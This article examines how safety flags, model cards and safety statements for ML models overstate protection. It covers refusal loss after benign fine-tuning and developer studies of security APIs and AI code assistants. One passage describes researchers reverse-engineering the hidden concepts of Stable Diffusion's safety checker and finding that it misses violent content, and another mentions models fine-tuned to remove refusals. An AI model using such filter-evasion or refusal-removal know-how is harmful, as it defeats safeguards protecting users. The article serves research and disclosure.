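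Opacus left secure mode off by default in version 1.4.0 (PyPI, Python's package index, has since listed version 1.6.0). With it off, that version displayed a warning that this was fine for experiments and much faster, but that users should turn secure mode on and retrain before production. Users therefore saw a warning about the gap as they created it, whereas Keras gave no such warning when it ignored `safe_mode`. But the Opacus warning only helps if someone remembers it at the end of a project, when retraining may take days of computing.

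The phrase "cryptographically strong" may also mislead users into thinking the guarantee is complete without the flag. A reply in *Cryptographically Secure RNG in Opacus*, another thread on PyTorch's forum, explains that if the generator choosing the batches is insecure, training is still differentially private, but the guarantee can't include the extra privacy from random sampling. In Chua and colleagues' example with the lower noise level, that was the difference between an ε of less than 2 and one of about 11. An attacker would have to predict the generator to exploit this, which is difficult, and it doesn't matter for an experiment on public data. But someone who trains on medical records and publishes the ε that Opacus reports should have the flag on.

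## Model cards and the safeguards they describe

An auditor can check a reported epsilon against the code, but most other statements about a model's safety are only text in its model card, and nothing connects that text to the weights. A developer can replace the weights and leave the card unchanged, or copy the card to a different model, and no error will appear.

### What a card is for

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release each trained model with a one- to two-page document about its purpose and performance. It suggested sections on intended uses, uses the developers advise against, test data, results and ethical considerations. It also recommended breaking the results down by group, because an average can hide a serious weakness. In the sample card for a smile detector, when the model detected a smile, it was wrong much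 more often for older men than for other groups.

Another sample card covers two versions of a classifier that estimates whether readers will find a comment toxic. Version 1 performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. Mitchell and colleagues used this to argue that developers should update the card with every release. A website that still ran version 1 but displayed only version 5's results would be describing a fairer model than the one scoring its users' comments.

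Hugging Face rescans a repository when someone changes it, but the model card stays the same until a person edits it. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) report in *AI Transparency Atlas* that developers rarely update a model's documentation, even after major changes to the model, though they give no figure.

Copied text is easy to find in model cards. The *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* is from CompVis, the research group that published the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its section on training begins by describing version 1-4, and a note explains that its section on misuse comes from the card for DALL·E Mini, a different image generator. Neither does much harm, since the two versions are closely related and the card credits the source of the misuse section. But a developer can copy a statement about safety training just as easily.

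### How many cards describe limits and tests

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large audit of model cards. In October 2022, Hugging Face had 74,970 model repositories. Fewer than half had a card, but those accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers searched 32,111 cards for keywords associated with each standard section. They found training information in 74.3%, limitations in 17.4% and evaluation of any kind in 15.4%. For the 100 most-downloaded models, the figures were 39% for limitations and 47% for evaluation.

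Newer audits have looked specifically for safety information. Mamirov and colleagues rated 100 cards on whether they covered each topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, searched the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models for safety-related keywords. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used software to extract standard fields from about 97,900 models. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, collected 2,688 models derived from four small base models. They filtered the cards by keyword and had a language model judge whether the remaining cards documented anything about safety.

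| Audit | Sample | Cards with safety information |
|---|---|---|
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards, 2025 | About 65% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models, January 2026 | 75.2% |
| *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* | About 97,900 models, 2026 | 9.8% |
| Han and Takahashi | 2,688 derived models, January 2026 | 5.5% |

The results vary so widely mostly because the researchers chose different models and counted different things. Chae and colleagues counted any card that contained at least one keyword, and the most common topic was information security. They complain that many cards give only general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the model was tested or what went wrong. Mamirov and colleagues also found that most cards with a safety evaluation described it superficially. The two high figures therefore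 overstate how many developers report real tests.

The low figures may be underestimates. The software behind the bill-of-materials study found limitations in 16.7% of models but an intended use in none. The zero can't be right, because *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. The software probably missed some statements about safety too.

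Among the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined, the number of downloads had almost no relationship with the amount of safety documentation. The amount depended more on the developer. Meta and Google tended to write more, and Alibaba's Qwen team less.

The European Union's AI Act may change some of this. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) notes that most audits predate the Act's application, and that much of the information the Act requires was missing or incomplete. According to Chae and colleagues, however, the Act's rules on disclosing safety risks apply mainly to models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Most fine-tuned models on a hub are much smaller.

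These audits mostly measure omissions. A card that leaves out safety tests is unhelpful, but it doesn't describe any protection. A specific statement about protection that is no longer true can do more damage.

### An inherited sentence

Suppose a company fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, by training it further on the company's own examples, none of which is harmful. The company publishes the result with a card that still contains a sentence from the base model's card. In this invented case, the sentence reads, "Safety training taught this model to refuse harmful requests."

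The safety training did take place, so the sentence is historically true, but readers will take it as a description of how the fine-tuned model behaves now.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured how misleading such a sentence could be. They fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, producing 138 versions, and tested each version on 288 harmful requests. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a light form of fine-tuning:

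| Version | Harmful requests answered, out of 288 |
|---|---|
| Meta's original | 2 |
| Six versions fine-tuned on narrow tasks, such as maths problems | 1 to 4 |
| Nine versions fine-tuned on general instructions | 98 to 170 |

The inherited sentence could appear on the model cards of all 15 fine-tuned versions. It would describe six fairly but badly mislead anyone who relied on the other nine. Across all eight base models, 84 of the 138 fine-tuned versions answered a share of harmful requests at least ten percentage points higher than their base model did.

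The company can't predict from the type of training data whether a model will keep refusing harmful requests. Training on maths problems left most models' refusals intact but substantially weakened one model's. When the same training was repeated with a different random seed, the share of harmful requests the model answered changed by as much as 26 percentage points, so test results for last month's version may not hold for this month's.

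The sentence was also vague to begin with. All eight original models had received safety training, yet they answered between 0.7% and 24.3% of the harmful requests.

Developers who don't copy the base model's card often write very little. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers about two million models, base models' cards are on average roughly twice as long as the cards of models derived from them. About 30% of derived models' cards contain wording that suggests a program generated them. A reader who finds almost nothing in a derived model's card may turn to the base model's card and apply its safety statements to the derived model, which has different weights.

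*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) states that a safety evaluation applies only to the version of a model that was tested, not to its derivatives. The company could easily follow this principle by writing, "Meta trained the base model to refuse harmful requests. We have not tested refusals since fine-tuning."

### Safety notes and measured safety

Han and Takahashi tested some of the models whose cards they had read, which the other audits did not do. They ran safety benchmarks on small fine-tuned models and compared the scores with those of the original chat models. The scores are on a scale of 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

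| Fine-tuned model | Safety note on the card | Change in general safety score | Change in cyber-misuse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model trained on safety data | Content safety | −14.2 | −29.9 |
| Model changed to stop refusing | Refusals removed | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Model trained to reason through instructions | None | +6.2 | +11.6 |
| Programming model | None | −13.5 | −15.8 |

The model with a note about content safety lost more safety than the one whose developer had announced the removal of its refusals. One model with no safety note became safer, and another became much less safe. Han and Takahashi also counted the announcement about refusals as safety documentation. That is fair, since users need to know about the removal, but even the 5.5% in their audit therefore includes cards that document a lack of protection.

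The comparison covers only 12 small models, which the researchers chose by hand, so it can't show how often safety notes mislead people in general. Every model also received the same system prompt (text that an application places before the user's message), which included an instruction to refuse unsafe requests. Without that instruction, the scores could have been quite different.

### Safeguards outside the weights

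A system prompt belongs to the application, so someone who downloads the weights doesn't receive it. The same is true of many other safeguards. A company that offers a chat app may also let other developers' programs call the model through an API, and may publish the weights. The protection then depends on how a person reaches the model:

| Safeguard | Chat app | API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
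| Refusals learned in training | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless later training weakens them |
| System prompt and filters in the app | Yes | No | No |
| Filters on the company's servers | Yes | Depends on the service | No |
| Suspension of abusive accounts | Yes | Yes | No |

A sentence such as "The assistant blocks requests for malware" could be true only for people who use the app. Similarly, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that a company that offers fine-tuning through its own API can detect and cut off people who use it to remove safeguards, but can't do this to someone who has downloaded the weights.

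Some developers publish a system card, which covers the whole deployed system. Mamirov and colleagues note that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 describes system-level protections as well as tests of the model. But they found that many system cards are too general to act on. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that a document about an AI service may also cover several models at once, so readers need to know which model a test result belongs to.

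Acceptable use policies, which list what users must not do, can also look like protection. Chae and colleagues found that only 21.2% of the 500 cards referred to such a policy. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the Qwen cards do not mention it. Even when a card links to a policy, the policy does not block anything, and developers of downloadable models often have no practical way to find out who is breaking it.

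The Stable Diffusion cards draw the distinction unevenly. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card*, preserved in a user's copy of the model, has a "Safety Module" section explaining that the developers intend people to use the model with the Safety Checker in Hugging Face's Diffusers library. This helps readers see that the checker is a separate component. The same page also lists other applications that can run the weights, without indicating whether they include a checker. CompVis's card for version 1-3 is otherwise almost identical but has no section on the checker. Both cards warn that the training data contains adult material and is "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms".

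### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stable Diffusion's safety checker was itself poorly documented. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) examined it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, soon after the model's public release. The checker inspected each finished image and blacked out any it classed as unsafe. A developer who knew only its name would reasonably infer that it covered the main kinds of disturbing image, including violence.

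The checker used CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and text into lists of numbers that are similar for related content, such as a picture of a dog and the word "dog". The checker compared each image with 17 stored concepts and blocked the image if it was too close to any of them.

The code was public, but it contained the concepts only as lists of numbers, so developers could not tell from reading it what the checker blocked. Rando and colleagues worked out 15 of the concepts exactly and found very close matches for the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sexual content, so the checker let violent and gory images through.

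The code worked as designed, whereas Keras's failure to pass on `safe_mode` was a bug. But the checker's name suggested broader protection than its list provided. Someone building a drawing app for children might have installed the checker and never added a filter for violence, because nothing indicated that the app needed one.

The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The researchers accepted this as a valid concern but thought the disadvantages of hiding the concepts outweighed it. The developers could also have addressed the concern without hiding the checker's scope, by writing "This filter covers only nudity and sexual content." That sentence contains nothing explicit and would have given the app's developer enough information.

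After the paper came out, the researchers learned that LAION, the organisation behind the training data, had published a plain list of the concepts in a separate repository. But Stable Diffusion's documentation did not link to it, and the list did not explain how the checker used the concepts.

### What the documentation contains now

The v1-4 card on Hugging Face now says that the checker compares images with "known hard-coded NSFW concepts" (NSFW stands for "not safe for work"). It still doesn't list the concepts or mention that they are all sexual. It gives a different reason for hiding them: to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. However, Rando and colleagues published the concepts in 2022.

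The card's list of misuses, borrowed from DALL·E Mini, includes "egregious violence and gore". A reader who sees that list and then the section on the checker could easily assume that the checker enforces the list. *Learning From the Best* mentions this card as an example of one with sections on intended use, misuse and limitations. The card does have these sections, but an audit that counts sections would not detect that readers could misunderstand them.

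The checker also has its own card, which was added after the weights, according to the repository history in CompVis' *stable-diffusion-safety-checker*. In CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, the entries for test data, metrics and results all read "More information needed". The only accuracy figures come from CLIP's card, and they measure how well CLIP classifies people by gender (over 96%), race and age, not how well the checker detects nudity.

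A proper evaluation might have revealed false alarms as well as gaps. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 harmless results. It blocked none when they substituted Joe Biden.

The broad description also appears in other software. Bumblebee, a library for running models in the Elixir programming language, describes the checker as a model for "detecting unsafe image content". A developer who finds the checker through Bumblebee has even less reason to suspect that it ignores violence.

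### Disclosure, not control

A model card can't stop anyone from misusing a model, and its inventors never suggested it could. Skops once ran code from malicious files while generating a card, but a finished card is only text. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)" and doubted that standards could soon prevent misleading cards. They recommended using cards alongside other measures, such as outside audits and deliberate attempts to make the model fail.

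This is a good defence of most of what cards contain. Few people would expect a warning against using a model for medical diagnosis to prevent that use, just as few would expect a toy's warning label to prevent misuse. Cards also give people information that helps them choose a model. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models.

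But disclosure is useful only if it is accurate. In the fine-tuning example, the company's inherited sentence misdescribes the model, and the fact that cards don't control models is no defense. The rise in downloads gives developers a commercial reason to make their cards reassuring.

### Tying claims to tests

Several proposals would make safety statements easier to check. Chae and colleagues, for example, suggest a separate safety card that names the models and synthetic data used to build a model, describes how its developers shaped its behaviour, and reports safety tests. A fine-tuned model's card would at least identify where the safety training happened.

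Test results on a model card also need details of how the tests were run. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study of 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, found that measured safety often changed substantially with the random seed and with temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's replies are. A single percentage on a card could therefore be accurate but hard to reproduce. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes linking reported results to logs of each test run, including the prompts, replies, scores and settings. Readers could then check whether the tested setup resembled the one they planned to use.

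Developers could go further and sign their test results. In *Laminator* (2024), protected hardware runs a test and signs a statement containing the result and a hash, or short fingerprint, of the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash, so a reader could see that a signed result belonged to the base model. The system covers accuracy, fairness and robustness, but a developer could presumably sign a refusal test in the same way.

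A signed result proves that a test ran, but not that the test was good. The signed guardrails that Jin and colleagues built have the same limit. A signed result also covers only what the developer tested. For example, a signature on Stable Diffusion's weights would not show whether an application had left out the safety checker.

Even without special hardware, a developer could write an entry like this invented one:

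```text
Refusal test: answered 2 of 288 harmful requests
Date: 14 March 2026
Weights tested: SHA-256 9f3a...c71e
Safeguards outside the weights: none
```

SHA-256 is a standard way to calculate a hash. Someone who downloads the weights can run it on the file and compare the result with the hash on the card. The developer could still lie about the test, but if someone carelessly copied the entry to a fine-tuned model's card, the hash would no longer match the weights.

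## Studies of how developers read flags, warnings and documentation

A flag or a model card misleads people only if they infer more protection from it than they get. In disputes about what a reasonable user would infer, such as the one over curl's name check, each side often relies on its own reading of the words. Several research teams have studied what developers infer by surveying them or watching them write code.

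### Comfort with `safe_mode=True`

Digregorio and colleagues recruited people for a survey through social media and direct contact with machine learning professionals. Sixty-two people completed it, and the analysis covers only the 53 who had loaded or shared a model. Thirty-three specialised in machine learning or AI and nine in cybersecurity. The researchers did not tell participants that they were studying security, because this might have made them look harder for risks.

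Respondents saw four short scripts, two for Keras and two for PyTorch, that each loaded a shared model. The scripts in each pair differed only in the value of one flag. Respondents rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running each script and explained any discomfort.

| Script | Mean comfort | Worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
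| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Some of this relief was justified, since both flags block some attacks. But four of the eight people who still worried about Keras with the flag on were cybersecurity specialists. Among the other 44 respondents, only four still saw a risk that the file could run code, although the researchers had already found several ways to make it do so.

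With the flags off, both scripts would let a malicious file run any code, yet 16 more people worried about the Keras one. Perhaps `safe_mode=False` sounds dangerous, while `weights_only=False` sounds like a request for a more complete file. If so, the word "safe" gives too much reassurance when the flag is on but a useful warning when it is off. The scripts also used different frameworks, so the names may not be the only reason.

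PyTorch's flag had a smaller effect, perhaps partly because the researchers told respondents that with `weights_only=True` they would need to get the model's definition separately, possibly by importing shared code. Digregorio and colleagues suggest that respondents may have seen this as a further risk.

The researchers used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in people's ratings by size, to check whether the differences could be due to chance. If the Keras flag had no effect on comfort, a result at least this strong would occur about three times in a billion (p = 3.14 × 10⁻⁹). For PyTorch, it would occur about five times in a thousand (p = 0.0054). The effect sizes were 0.87 for Keras and 0.42 for PyTorch, out of a maximum of 1.

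These tests don't make the 53 volunteers a representative sample, and the researchers call the results indicative. Respondents also saw each flag both on and off, which drew their attention to it. Someone copying a script from a tutorial might not notice the flag. Nobody saw the Keras flag under another name, so the survey can't separate the effect of the word "safe" from the sensible belief that a protection is better on than off.

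In the same survey, 39 of the 53 said that using a hub that scans uploads, such as Hugging Face, would make them more comfortable.

### Developers who trusted their own insecure code

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) studied developers' beliefs about their own code in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*. They emailed about 52,000 Python developers found through GitHub, without mentioning cryptography, and randomly assigned each participant one of five encryption libraries. The tasks included creating a key and encrypting data. To give participants a reason to care about security, the instructions described an app for volunteers who document abuses such as child labour and whose devices might be confiscated and hacked.

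Afterwards, the 256 participants in the final analysis reviewed their code and rated its security. Of their 396 working solutions, 78 (about 20%) were insecure even though the participants who wrote them believed they were secure. Neither the choice of library nor a background in security significantly affected how often this happened.

The library did affect how secure the code was. Keyczar, PyNaCl and cryptography.io were designed to be easy to use, partly by giving users fewer decisions to make. The odds that a working solution was secure were 25 times as high with Keyczar, 19 times with cryptography.io and 11 times with PyNaCl as with PyCrypto, a popular library with more options. Odds here are the number of secure solutions for each insecure one. For example, if 20% of PyCrypto solutions were secure, 19 times the odds would mean about 83%.

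PyCrypto also had an unsafe default. If a developer didn't specify how to encrypt data longer than one block, the library used ECB, which encrypts identical blocks identically and so leaves patterns visible. Some participants got ECB by default, while others chose it themselves. PyCrypto's documentation included an example that used it.

Because Keyczar was poorly documented, participants using it produced only 23 working solutions, 18 of them secure. Developers who can't get a secure library to work will probably switch to another one. Certificate validation was the hardest task regardless of the library. Only 22% of the participants who attempted it produced working code, and none of that code was secure.

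cryptography.io is divided into a simple layer called "recipes" and a complex one called "hazmat", short for hazardous materials. Participants did well on tasks they could mostly complete with recipes, and worse on those that required hazmat. The name is a clear warning, but it could not help people whose task left them no alternative.

Of the 1,571 volunteers who consented, 337 reached the final survey, and the dropout rate varied by library. Those who persisted with a difficult library may have been more skilled, which could make the library look better than it was.

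### A warning that includes the repair

Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018), in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, tested whether a library could correct such mistakes as they happened. They modified PyCrypto to print a red warning when a program ran with a weak encryption method. The warning included the file and line, an explanation of the risk, suggested replacement code, and instructions for turning the warning off. Fifty-three developers each completed two of Acar and colleagues' tasks with either the original library or the modified one.

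The warning appeared for 11 solutions, and developers made eight of them secure. In the group without warnings, 22 solutions had faults that would have triggered a warning, and developers made only one of them secure. Five of the eight repairs followed the advice only in part, using a different secure setting from the one suggested. Two of the developers seemed to have trouble getting the suggested code to run. The warnings had no significant effect on how usable developers found the library.

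Another five people saw a warning and then left the study. Even if all five count as failures, half of the warnings led to secure code.

The researchers had written warnings for only some mistakes, so the modified library gave no warning in half of the 22 insecure cases in its group. A developer who has seen a library warn about a weak cipher may take the absence of other warnings as approval, as a Hugging Face user might with "No issue". The results faintly suggest this, though the groups were too small to confirm it. In the encryption task, everyone who saw a warning correctly judged whether their final code was secure, compared with 66% of similar cases in the group using the original library. In the key storage task, where many faults triggered no warning, 73% of the judgements were correct with the modified library and 100% with the original.

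The experiment also covered only one session. Gorski and colleagues left it to later work to determine whether developers would still read the warning after seeing it many times.

Documentation is harder to test, partly because readers disagree about what it says. Eleven of the PyCrypto users in Acar and colleagues' study chose DES, an obsolete cipher, and nine of them cited blog posts or forum answers containing insecure code. Acar and colleagues write that PyCrypto's documentation discouraged DES, but Gorski and colleagues write that it described DES as cryptographically secure. The two teams may have read different pages, in which case a developer in a hurry could have found only one of them.

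### Warning or stopping

In *I inherently just trust that it works* (2024), Song, Sarathy and colleagues asked 17 data analysts to think aloud while using differential privacy libraries. They randomly assigned nine to IBM's Diffprivlib and eight to OpenDP. The first task was to calculate a private average of people's incomes.

To add the right amount of noise, the library needs upper and lower limits for the incomes. If the user doesn't supply them, Diffprivlib takes them from the data and warns of a privacy leak, but still returns an answer. OpenDP instead stops with an error when the user leaves out information it needs or supplies the wrong type of number.

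| | Diffprivlib | OpenDP |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first attempt | 3 of 9 | 8 of 8 |
| Average time | 7.5 minutes | 18.4 minutes |
| Average number of errors encountered | 1.5 | 7.3 |

Five Diffprivlib users triggered the warning about limits. Two participants didn't notice it until the researchers pointed it out, and others misunderstood it or played it down. One of them, D13, said "if I'm just developing quickly, it's fine", reasoning that the largest value in the data was probably a good limit. That value is the closest upper limit, but using it reveals something about the person with the highest income. Counting mistakes would have shown only that D13 left the fault in place. D13's comments while thinking aloud showed that they had read the warning but misunderstood the risk, so a larger or redder warning would not have helped.

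A more experienced participant asked, "Why not just throw an error and not release the answer". OpenDP's results support this approach, but none of its users got beyond the first task, two needed substantial help, and one said they would have given up outside the study. Their most common error came from mixing whole numbers with decimals, which seemed to them unrelated to privacy. Users who are stopped this often may switch to a more permissive library.

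The interviews also showed that participants did little to check what they trusted. Some said that links to research papers reassured them, but nobody opened one. In another exercise, the researchers replaced low incomes with missing values. Diffprivlib's function for such data, `nanmean`, skipped the missing values but calculated the noise as if they were still there. Each person affects an average more when it includes fewer values, so the noise was too small. No participant noticed anything odd until they ran code that plotted many results. Two then looked at the source code, and one found the cause. D13 said they inherently trusted the library's calculations.

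A page listing OpenDP's known weaknesses increased trust among two of the more expert participants. This may encourage maintainers who worry that admitting limits will scare users away, though two people are not much evidence.

### When an AI assistant chooses the settings

Many developers now let an AI assistant write the code that calls a security library. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers complete one Java task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. The researchers told participants that the code's security would be assessed.

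One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. All 44 programs worked, and 41 checked that a trusted authority had signed the server's certificate, but none checked that the name in the certificate matched the server's name. Java's defaults explain the difference, because at this level the signature check is on and the name check is off. Georgiev and colleagues had found the same missing name check in Java software in 2012. Copilot made little difference to either result. Only four participants acknowledged that their connection code was insecure.

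The other task involved getting permission to read a Gmail inbox. Copilot, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, raised the number of fully working programs from 10 of 22 to 20 of 22, but again none was fully secure.

Coding assistants sometimes warn about their own code. One participant told Copilot to act as a security expert, and it wrote code that accepted every certificate, with advice to replace that part "for production use". It corrected the code when the participant asked it to double-check. The researchers then added a request for a security review to 38 saved conversations. Copilot fixed 13 of the 14 programs that used an outdated or unspecified version of the encryption protocol. It added the missing name check to only 42% of the programs that needed it and mentioned the problem in 45% of the rest, leaving about a third with neither a repair nor a warning.

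*Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes a model that wrote insecure code and added the comment "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" The comment is accurate but has no effect when the program runs. In an example from *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025), a programmer needed help with stray characters in a web address. The code also contained `verify=False`, which turns off certificate checks, and none of the models tested mentioned the setting.

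Models misuse security functions much less often when they get specific warnings before they start coding. In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Llama 3.3 write 23,760 Java programs under 11 sets of conditions. When the models saw only the task, 36.6% of GPT-5.5's valid programs and 58.5% of Llama's misused a security function. These rates fell by 22 to 33 percentage points when the models also saw passages that the better search methods found in a collection of documentation, code examples and known mistakes. When GPT-5.5 received only descriptions of known mistakes, the researchers found none of those mistakes in its 1,016 valid programs.

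That last result is less impressive than it looks, because the descriptions came from the same earlier research as the tasks and the marking criteria, and so may have given away some of the answers. GPT-5.5 also ran with its reasoning turned off, so the 36.6% may overstate how often it makes these mistakes in normal use.

### Remedies and their evidence

| Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness |
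|---|---|---|
| Fewer choices | 11 to 25 times the odds of secure code (Acar and colleagues) | The libraries also differed in other ways, such as documentation |
| Safer defaults | 41 of 44 programs kept a check that was on, and none added one that was off (Mousavi and colleagues) | The two checks also differed in difficulty |
| A warning with replacement code | 8 of 11 solutions repaired, against 1 of 22 without it (Gorski and colleagues) | One session, with few warnings |
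| An error instead of a warning | 8 of 8 correct, against 3 of 9 (Song and colleagues) | The two libraries differed in many other ways |
| Telling an AI model about known mistakes | None of those mistakes in 1,016 programs (Lu and colleagues) | The descriptions matched the marking criteria |
| Plainer names | No direct test | |

The evidence on warnings is the best controlled, because Gorski and colleagues compared two versions of one library that differed only in the warning. None of these studies included a similar comparison for error messages. Song and colleagues recommend that error messages explain what is missing and offer a safe way to continue, such as using part of the privacy budget to estimate the limits. This could avoid much of the frustration that OpenDP caused, but they did not test it.

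Digregorio and colleagues recommend that labels match what the code guarantees. The advice is sensible, but the evidence that it would help is indirect. In *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code*, Brun, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested 129 developers on 22 Python interfaces, repeating an earlier experiment with 109 developers and 24 Java interfaces. In both languages, developers reasoned less accurately about interfaces with "blindspots", features that are easy to misunderstand in ways that create vulnerabilities. This supports removing the blindspots, but it doesn't show that changing a label would be enough.

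A plainly named flag can still confuse developers. The name `trust_remote_code` describes the flag's effect fairly directly, yet *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found persistent confusion about running remote code in more than 600 developer discussions. People who understand a flag have less reason to post about it, so the discussions can't show how common the confusion is. They suggest that users need more information than a name can hold, such as whether the code can read their files.

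Researchers could test how a flag's name affects developers' understanding by showing half of them `safe_mode=True` and the other half `block_lambda_code=True`, with the same documentation, and asking what a malicious file could still do. Counting correct answers would be more useful than measuring how comfortable developers feel, because a name may make them nervous without helping them understand the risk.
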